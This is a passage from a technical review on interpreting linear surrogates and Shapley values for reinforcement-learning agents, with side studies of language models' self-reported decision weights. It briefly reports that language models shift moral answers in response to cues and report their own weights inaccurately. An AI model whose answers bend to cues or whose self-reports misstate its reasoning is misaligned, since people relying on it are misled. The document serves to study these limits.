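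Because the rules are part of the agent, their coefficients are exact. But Wabartha and Pineau state plainly that the method does not measure feature importance. A feature can have a coefficient of zero in the rule that computes the action and still decide which rule that is. In the corridor, one would use f = x for food and f = −x for ghosts, with positive f meaning right. The ghost flag g appears in neither rule, and yet it reverses the agent's every move. The selecting network is as opaque as any other, so the influence of g would be hidden inside it. (This caveat is easy to lose: *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* cites Wabartha and Pineau's paper as an example of feature-importance analysis.)

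Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, replace the opaque selector with a simple one. They give each of a set of reference points its own linear rule and apply the rule of the point nearest the current state. Unlike the HyperCombinator, this model is a surrogate, fitted to the recorded actions of a trained agent. They start with one rule for all states, then find states that are far from their reference point and for which the agent's critic, a network that estimates the return of an action, gives the rule's action a low value. They group these states, place new reference points among them, and repeat the cycle.

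The averages over 20 runs per task show how many rules this takes:

| Task | Agent's return | Surrogate's return | Number of linear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal (walking around a pit) | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot) | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

Placing the new points at random gave similar returns on the first three tasks but needed roughly two to three times as many rules. On BipedalWalker, it needed 364 rules and its return was lower.

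These versions of MountainCar and LunarLander let the agent set the strength of its engines. The lander has eight features and two engine settings, so each rule contains 18 numbers, and 56 rules contain about 1,000. Each number is as readable as a coefficient in CartPole, but there are too many to read. For BipedalWalker, the surrogate is even larger and loses more than a quarter of the return.

A run on MountainCar with only three rules is small enough to study in full. F is the force on the car, positive to the right, x is its position and v its velocity:

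| Where the rule applies | Rule |
|---|---|
| Left-hand slope | F = −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660 |
| Around the valley floor | F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567 |
| Right-hand slope | F = 1.000 |

The importance of position relative to velocity depends on where the car is. In the sample run that Deproost and colleagues describe, the car changes rules near x = −0.75 and x = −0.31. To the left of −0.75, the position term varies by about 4.1 and the velocity term by 4.2 over the full range of velocities, so the two matter about equally. Around the valley floor, the position term varies by 0.8 and the velocity term by 5.6, so velocity matters seven times as much. On the right-hand slope, both coefficients are zero and the car simply accelerates. Position still matters there in the way that Wabartha and Pineau describe, because it determines that the third rule applies.

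Deproost and colleagues concede that the borders between regions may be too complex to offer any insight, and they leave a better description of them to future work. With more pieces, each coefficient describes the agent more accurately in a smaller set of states, but more of the explanation depends on the borders. According to *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, no class of policies offers the best trade-off between interpretability and performance in all tasks.

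### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

A low value from the critic doesn't necessarily mean that the rule chose a bad action. If the lander is already tumbling towards the ground, every action has a low value. The procedure of Deproost and colleagues may therefore add rules for bad situations in which the existing rule already imitates the policy well enough.

The advantage, which Dispoto and colleagues use to fit their linear surrogate, avoids this problem because it compares actions within the same state. They start from a lower bound on the difference between the surrogate's return and the agent's:

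difference ≥ A − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³)

Here A is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions in the states the agent visits. D measures how far the action probabilities of the two policies differ in the state where they differ most. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The bound shows why both terms belong in the fit, but it guarantees almost nothing about the surrogate's return. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the factor in front of D² is 495,000, while the return cannot exceed 100 if each reward is at most 1. Unless D is below about 0.014, the bound does not rule out the surrogate losing the entire return. In their algorithm, Dispoto and colleagues replace D² with a sum of squared differences and give that sum an adjustable weight.

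Weighting states by how many points a wrong move loses can reverse the sign of a coefficient. In the corridor with four fifths food, suppose that moving away from food loses 1 point and moving into a ghost loses 10. The surrogate f = 0.5 + 0.3x moves into a ghost in 20 of every 100 states and loses 200 points. If we weight each state by that loss (a simpler scheme than theirs), the same regression gives f = 0.5 − 0.21x. This surrogate always moves away from both food and ghosts, and it loses only 80 points, although its fidelity drops from 80 to 20 per cent.

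The agent is the same in both fits, but x has a positive coefficient in one and a negative coefficient in the other. The first fit describes what the agent usually does, and the second describes what it does when the stakes are high. Neither describes the agent as a whole, so a reader needs to know what the surrogate was fitted to match to interpret the sign.

In the pendulum task with 100 actions, Dispoto and colleagues fitted surrogates to 3, 5 or 10 recorded runs of a DQN agent and repeated each fit with six random seeds. Adding the advantage raised the average return and reduced its variation compared with imitation alone. One would expect this, because imitation treats two actions with the same force as different, and small errors soon bring the pendulum down. Imitation alone was enough in a version of Mountain Car with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm.

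Their most readable result comes from financial trading. The agent could buy one unit of an asset, sell one short or do nothing, and its state contained prices, trading volumes and times. It estimated returns with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and most features were important according to XGBoost's own importance scores. The linear surrogate's coefficients suggested a much simpler rule, which was to buy when the quantity that traders are bidding for at the best price exceeds the quantity on offer, and sell short when it is smaller. The two quantities had coefficients of similar size and opposite sign. Since both are amounts of the same asset, this is one of the few cases where a reader can compare raw coefficients with little risk, if the two quantities vary by similar amounts.

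The rule makes economic sense, and Dispoto and colleagues note that it is profitable when trading is free. But they compare the surrogate with the agent by profit, and a surrogate can earn most of an agent's profit without matching most of its decisions. The importance scores suggest that the agent uses many more features than the rule does. The rule may be the profitable core of what the agent learned, with the other features adding small corrections, but comparing profits can't establish that. Dispoto and colleagues say the method's main weakness is the limited flexibility of linear models.

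### Features without names

People can understand features such as "bid quantity" and "vertical velocity", but not the 16 screen features in the Atari studies, which a neural network computes from four successive frames of 84 × 84 pixels. In ReShap's linear equation for the PPO agent in MsPacman, feature 12 has a large negative coefficient, so a higher value lowers the predicted action number. But nobody knows what has to happen on the screen for feature 12 to rise. It could be a ghost coming closer, a corridor opening to the left or something people have no name for.

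Even a surrogate that matched the agent in every state would explain only how 16 numbers lead to an action. It would not explain how the network turns 28,224 pixel values into those 16 numbers, which is most of the network's computation. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) makes the same distinction. It reserves the term "linear policy" for policies linear in the state itself, and notes that policies linear in learned features may perform better but are harder to interpret because of the complex transformation that comes first.

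The numbering of the features doesn't help explain the policy either, because it is arbitrary. In the October 2025 paper, Qian and colleagues observe that features numbered above 10 contributed most in MsPacman, while some lower-numbered features also had a strong influence in RoadRunner. But swapping features 3 and 12 inside the network, along with the weights that the next layer applies to them, would not change how the agent plays. And if each agent learned its own features during training, as is usual, feature 12 of the PPO agent does not correspond to feature 12 of the DQN agent.

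Explanations in words can hide the problem. For one decision of the MsPacman tree, a language model wrote that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This is correct but only repeats the path through the tree. Participants in the two human studies could likewise work out the tree's action by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing what the numbers stood for.

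Qian and colleagues plan to use models that process images and text together to obtain features with a meaning. LunarLander does not need such models because its features are already physical quantities. Labeling a learned feature "ghost nearby" would be a new claim about the network, and it could be wrong. A feature might also respond to a ghost on the left in one part of the maze and to fruit on the right in another. No short name would fit such a feature, and the sign of its coefficient would have no single meaning in the game.

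## How can a reading of the coefficients be checked?

An analyst who has only the recorded episodes can refit the surrogate many times and see how much its coefficients vary. If the trained agent is also available, the analyst can see how it acts in states missing from the record.

### Refitting on resampled episodes

Qian and colleagues recorded 200 episodes for each of their CartPole agents. The bootstrap draws 200 episodes at random from such a record, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then fits the surrogate to the drawn episodes, notes the coefficients and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of a coefficient's values give an interval for it, and the share of refits in which its sign changes shows how far to trust its direction.

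Resampling should draw whole episodes, because successive states are so similar. A record of 200 episodes, each 500 steps long, holds 100,000 states. But if the features and the surrogate's errors barely changed within an episode, these states would carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. Resampling single states would then make the intervals about 22 times too narrow.

The resampling loop should include every step that uses the data. For SILVER, this means recomputing the Shapley values, the groups and the boundary points from each resampled set of episodes. Resampling only the 36 boundary points in MsPacman would treat those points as fixed, but it would still reveal the weakest coefficients. If a feature is non-zero at only one point, about 36 per cent of the resamples will omit that point and so contain no data for estimating the feature's coefficient.

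A stricter test collects new material instead of reusing the old. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) examines how language models shift their answers to moral dilemmas in response to a cue, and regresses the shift on the cue's "distance". The study generated new cues several times and refitted the regression on about 80 trials each time. The coefficient kept its sign in 19 of 20 fits. The exception was a coefficient of +0.008 in one fit for GPT-5.4, which the paper describes as well within one standard deviation of the average for that model's refits. If that average is negative, it must be less than one standard deviation from zero, so 80 trials are too few to settle the sign for this model.

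The published SILVER and ReShap equations have no intervals for their coefficients. Even a narrow interval would show only that the same procedure gives similar coefficients on similar episodes. If two angle sensors give identical readings in every episode, they will also do so in every resample, and a ridge penalty will split the weight equally between them each time. The linear regressions for LunarLander could likewise have narrow intervals around coefficients that depend on how the engines were numbered.

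### Changing one feature and querying the agent

In the CartPole state used earlier (x = 0.1, x′ = 0, θ = 0.05, θ′ = 0.2), SILVER's equation for the DQN agent predicts a push to the right, switching to the left if x alone falls below −0.545. Anyone who has the network can test this by lowering x in small steps, feeding in each state and noting where the action changes. A switch near −0.5 would support both the sign of the position coefficient and its size relative to the rest of the equation. If the network switched at −2, or switched twice, the equation would describe it poorly around this state.

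Querying the network in a few hundred visited states would show how often the equation is right. The same queries also measure a feature's importance without a surrogate, as the share of visited states in which changing the feature by one standard deviation changes the action. Many of these changes won't alter the action, so it helps to also record the network's action probabilities or estimated returns, which usually shift before the action does.

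However, the altered state may never occur. In one LunarLander state that Qian and colleagues print, the craft is at an altitude of 1.374 and neither leg touches the ground. Setting the left leg's flag to 1 describes a craft whose left leg is touching the ground at that altitude. The network will still return an action, but its training did not shape its response to this input. As with the ship's faulty sensor, the result matters mainly to someone preparing for a sensor failure.

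In CartPole, most combinations of the four features are physically possible, and the simulator can start from them, but a good agent may never reach them. Correlation between features makes this more likely. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, then among states with the same value of the first, the standard deviation of the second is only 0.44 times its overall value. Changing the second feature by one overall standard deviation therefore moves it by 2.3 of these smaller standard deviations. One can use smaller steps, or report results separately for altered states far from every recorded one.

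### Designing inputs with uncorrelated features

Psychologists who study human judgement face the same problem with correlated inputs. Among real job applicants, education and test scores tend to rise together, so a manager's past decisions may not show which one the manager relies on. In policy capturing, researchers write profiles in which the attributes vary independently, ask the judge to rate or choose between them, and fit a regression to the answers. The coefficients describe the judge's policy. Political scientists use a related method, the conjoint experiment, to study opinions.

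Asking judges directly for their weights is a poor substitute. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compared the weights people reported with the weights that guided their choices. The best match was a correlation of about 0.80, in an experiment by Morris and colleagues on choices between options with several attributes. Other studies found weaker matches.

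Nobody knows the true weights behind people's choices, so Plunkett and colleagues instilled known weights in two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as ceiling height. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights, and then fitted logistic regressions to 50 new choices that the models made on each character's behalf. The estimated weights had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the true ones. The correlations may fall short of 1 because the models didn't learn the weights perfectly or because 50 choices are too few to estimate five weights precisely. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

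The models' own reports were less accurate. Their correlations with the estimated weights were 0.54 and 0.50, rising to 0.74 and 0.75 after training on examples of correct reports.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, applied the method to choices that nobody had trained into the models. In one of their tasks, a language model chooses between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Coding the ratings as −1, 0 and 1 and subtracting one drug's from the other's gives four differences, and the logistic regression is

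log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

They fitted it to 400 problems for each of eight model settings, with two themes besides drugs, and swapped the labels A and B in half of the prompts.

All four attributes have the same three levels, so the coefficients need no scaling, although "high" safety and "high" durability have only the label in common. The differences between options on each attribute are slightly correlated, because Freedman and Toni kept only pairs that involve a trade-off, where each option is better on at least one attribute. If the levels are equally likely, the correlation between any two differences is about −0.19, which raises the standard errors by about 10 per cent. This effect is small compared with that of the correlations in an agent's own record.

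The regressions predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on 100 new problems per theme, and a rule with equal weights was 11 per cent less accurate. When Freedman and Toni asked the models to name the most important attribute, the answer matched the largest term in the regression only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of these mismatches mean little, because when two terms are nearly equal, neither is clearly the most important. The models' answers differed from the regression in 11.0 per cent of cases where the largest term was much larger than the second, and in 42.0 per cent where the two were closest.

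They then tested the ranking by intervention. Setting an attribute to "medium" for both options makes its difference zero, which removes only its term from the equation. In 314 cases, the regression and the model's answer pointed to different attributes. Setting the attribute identified by the regression to "medium" changed the decision 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent for the attribute named in the model's answer. Deleting the attribute from the prompt gave similar figures, 59.2 and 36.0 per cent. This is good evidence that the coefficients capture something about how these models decide, at least in small artificial problems.

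Repeating a question doesn't replace varying it. *Left Leaning Models* (2025), a conjoint experiment on how language models judge economic policy, has 64,000 observations but only 640 combinations of vignette and model, each run 100 times. As with episodes, an analyst should resample the vignettes rather than the individual answers.

*LAMP* (2025) alters the importance weights that a language model reports for its own decision, queries the model for a new probability each time, and fits a local linear model to the results. The paper warns that the coefficients show which reported weights affect the probability when changed, and shouldn't be used to explain the language model's underlying mechanism.

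For a CartPole agent, one could sample the four features independently, query the network in a few thousand of the resulting states, and fit the surrogate to its actions. This removes the correlations that the agent's behaviour creates, but it also fills the data with states the agent never visits. If the network is far from linear, the coefficients will then be averages over behaviour that is irrelevant to the task.

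The levels chosen for each feature also affect the coefficients. Suppose a policy pushes right when f = x₁ − 0.5x₂ is positive. If each feature is either −1 or 1, the policy pushes right when x₁ = 1 and left when x₁ = −1. A regression on these actions gives x₂ a coefficient of zero, because x₂ is never large enough to reverse the decision. Adding a middle level of 0 to both features includes states in which x₂ determines the action, and its coefficient becomes −0.33 times that of x₁. The true ratio is −0.5, so even this design is too coarse to recover the relative size of the coefficients. If the network's scores are available, regressing them instead of the actions loses less information.

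### What each measure of importance answers

Even with an exact equation and perfect data, different measures of importance can disagree. For f = x₁ − 0.5x₂, where both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they give:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled coefficient | 1 | −0.5 | How far does f move if this feature alone rises by one standard deviation? |
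| Correlation with f | 0.93 | 0.68 | Does f tend to be high when this feature is high? |
| Variance explained only by this feature | 0.54 | 0.14 | How much of the variation in f becomes unpredictable without this feature? |
| Shapley share of explained variance | 0.70 | 0.30 | What is this feature's share if the features divide all the variation in f? |

The variance of f is 0.35. On its own, x₁ explains 0.93², or 86 per cent, of it, which leaves 14 per cent for x₂ to add. Alone, x₂ explains 46 per cent, which leaves 54 per cent for x₁. A feature's Shapley share is the average of what it explains when added first and when added last, which for x₁ is (86 + 54)/2 = 70 per cent. The Shapley shares always add up to the total. The amounts that only one feature can explain add up to 68 per cent here, because either feature could explain the other 32 per cent.

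Both variance measures discard the sign, so they don't show that x₂ has a negative coefficient but a positive correlation with f. When the features are uncorrelated, most of the differences disappear. Both variance measures then give 0.8 and 0.2, and the correlations with f have the same signs as the coefficients. When the correlation between the features is 0.5, x₂ is a suppressor with no association with f, but its Shapley share is still 0.125.

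The effect of removing a feature can depend heavily on whether the rule is refitted. Suppose an engineer removes the sensor for x₂ to save money. If the engineer refits the rule to use x₁ alone, the new rule fails to capture 14 per cent of the variance of f. If the old rule keeps running with x₂ fixed at its average, the error is 0.5x₂, whose variance is 0.25, or 71 per cent of the variance of f. The first figure measures how replaceable the sensor is, and the second measures how much the existing rule depends on it.

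All these measures concern f, while an agent's behaviour depends only on which side of the boundary f lies. A voting example from Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, shows how much this can matter. Two parties have 49 seats each in a parliament of 100, a third has 2, and a vote needs a majority. Written as a linear rule, the vote passes if

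49a + 49b + 2c > 50

where each letter is 1 if that party votes yes and 0 if it votes no. Any two parties can pass a vote and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the parties vote yes independently half of the time, all three features have the same spread, and the scaled coefficients still differ by a factor of 24.5. Yet the small party decides the result whenever the large ones disagree, which is in half of all votes, and each large party decides it equally often.

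### Explaining a single decision

People often explain why an agent chose an action in a particular state by listing each coefficient times the feature's value, but these products depend on where each feature's zero is set.

Measuring each feature from its mean keeps its contribution from depending on where its zero is set, because moving the zero moves the mean by the same amount. The contribution of feature i becomes wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the feature's mean. If the features are independent, this is also its Shapley value. When only some features are known, the expected value of f is calculated from their actual values and the means of the others. Revealing feature i replaces wᵢmᵢ with wᵢxᵢ, whichever features are already known, so the average change over all orders of revealing the features is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ).

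With correlated features, wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) is still the interventional Shapley value. The observational, or conditional, Shapley value instead estimates the unknown features from the known ones.

For the two-feature policy with correlation 0.9, take the state x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 1, where f is −0.1 and the agent pushes left. If both means are zero and the features are jointly normal, the two kinds give:

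| Contribution | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times deviation from the mean | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Conditional Shapley value | −0.14 | 0.04 | −0.10 |

Both signs are reversed. If we learn x₂ first, its high value suggests that x₁ is high as well, so the expected f rises from 0 to 0.40. Learning that x₁ is only 0.4 then lowers it by 0.50. If we learn x₁ first, the expected f rises to 0.22, and learning x₂ then lowers it by 0.32. Averaging each feature's changes over the two orders gives −0.14 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂.

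The first row shows what would happen if one input changed. Returning x₂ alone to its mean would raise f to 0.4 and switch the push to the right. The second row shows how each value changes an observer's expectation, and here x₁ is surprisingly low given x₂. The 0.04 is not evidence that raising x₂ favours pushing right.

ReShap contains both kinds of account. Qian and colleagues define their Shapley values conditionally, but the language model multiplies coefficients by values in its explanation of the MsPacman decision, described earlier (+3.42 for feature 13 and −3.71 for feature 6). Its instructions were to report the weighted terms that pushed the result most, and the only inputs they listed were the task, the equation and the current features. Without the features' averages, the language model could not have measured contributions from the means.

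Those averages could change the explanation a lot. If feature 13 had a mean of 15, its value of 12.54 would be below average and its contribution would be −0.67 instead of +3.42. Features that are zero in this state could also contribute. Feature 12 has a coefficient of −0.892, so if its mean were 1, its value of zero would raise the prediction by 0.89. Zero may still be a sensible reference point if it means the feature is inactive, but the explanation should then state this choice.

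Ranking the terms by size also doesn't identify which one determined the action. The prediction is 6.76, which rounds to 7. Setting feature 13 to zero would give 3.35, or action 3, which this agent never used in the record. Setting feature 6 to zero would give 10.47, which the method reduces to 8, the highest action number. But setting either of the smaller terms to zero, feature 9 (which adds 0.84) or feature 11 (which adds 0.54), would also change the action, to 6. All four non-zero features are therefore necessary for action 7 in this equation. Finding out whether any of them is necessary for the agent's own choice would require testing the network.

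### When Shapley values and coefficients disagree

In LunarLander, vertical velocity ranks first by Shapley value for all three agents but has the smallest linear coefficient for the DQN agent (−0.0293). The conflict is milder for the A2C agent. Qian and colleagues rank horizontal position second by Shapley value, but its coefficient (0.0504) is the second smallest, well below the magnitude of horizontal velocity's coefficient (0.912).

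Several things could produce such a mismatch:

| Possible cause | A test |
|---|---|
| Effects on different engines cancel in a regression on action numbers | Renumber the actions and refit |
| The feature's effect changes direction from state to state | Change the feature alone in many visited states and query the network |
| Conditional Shapley values credit the feature with information it shares with others | Recompute them with the unknown features drawn from their overall distribution |
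| The surrogate responds to different features from the network | Compute Shapley values for the surrogate and compare them with the network's |
| The estimated Shapley values are inaccurate | Recompute them with more states or another approximation |

The second cause has its effect because Shapley values are averaged by size, ignoring sign, whereas opposite effects cancel in a coefficient. In the corridor with equal numbers of food items and ghosts, both linear coefficients are zero. Knowing only the object's side, or only whether it is a ghost, leaves each move equally likely, but knowing both determines the move. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore +0.25 or −0.25 in every state, and its average absolute value is 0.25.

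Renumbering the actions would need some care, because the Shapley values may also depend on the numbers. For an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, the paper's formula averages the actions, so with four engine commands it would average their numbers. Computing separate Shapley values for the choice of each engine would avoid this problem.

The estimates could plausibly be inaccurate even with eight features. Each state requires 256 averages, one for every set of known features, and hardly any recorded states match exactly on a continuous quantity such as velocity. A program therefore has to approximate what the agent would do given partial information. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Simsek (2025) describe the amount of computation required as an obstacle to using these values and propose a faster approximation. Several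 causes in the table can apply at once, and how much each contributes can't be determined from the published equations and rankings.

### Whether people read coefficients correctly

A correct equation is of little use to people who misread it. The two human studies described earlier used only decision trees. In both, Qian and colleagues showed participants four MsPacman states, measured accuracy and response time, and asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 5.

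It isn't entirely clear which tree the 50 people in the ReShap study saw. Qian and colleagues say that they based the questions on the new tree, which checks feature 13, then feature 7 and then feature 11. But the questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, which the older tree, from October 2025, checks in its worked example. The second question fits the older tree, since its values (6,892.513 for feature 12, 765.015 for feature 4 and 6,187.522 for feature 2) all fall below that tree's thresholds and lead to action 7. The appendix may include the old questions by mistake, or the new participants may have used the old tree.

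Following a decision tree only requires comparing numbers with thresholds. It doesn't involve judging whether a large weight means a large influence, or what a sign means when two features move together. Trust ratings don't measure these skills either, since people can trust an equation they misinterpret.

An experiment with linear equations would have to test interpretation separately from arithmetic. Given SILVER's DQN equation, a participant could calculate f correctly in every state and still conclude from the coefficients 1.09 and 0.5 that the pole's angle matters more than the cart's position. Experimenters could ask participants which of the two could reverse the push in the CartPole state above if it alone changed, within the limits of the task. The correct answer is the position, but a participant who compares only the coefficients would choose the angle.
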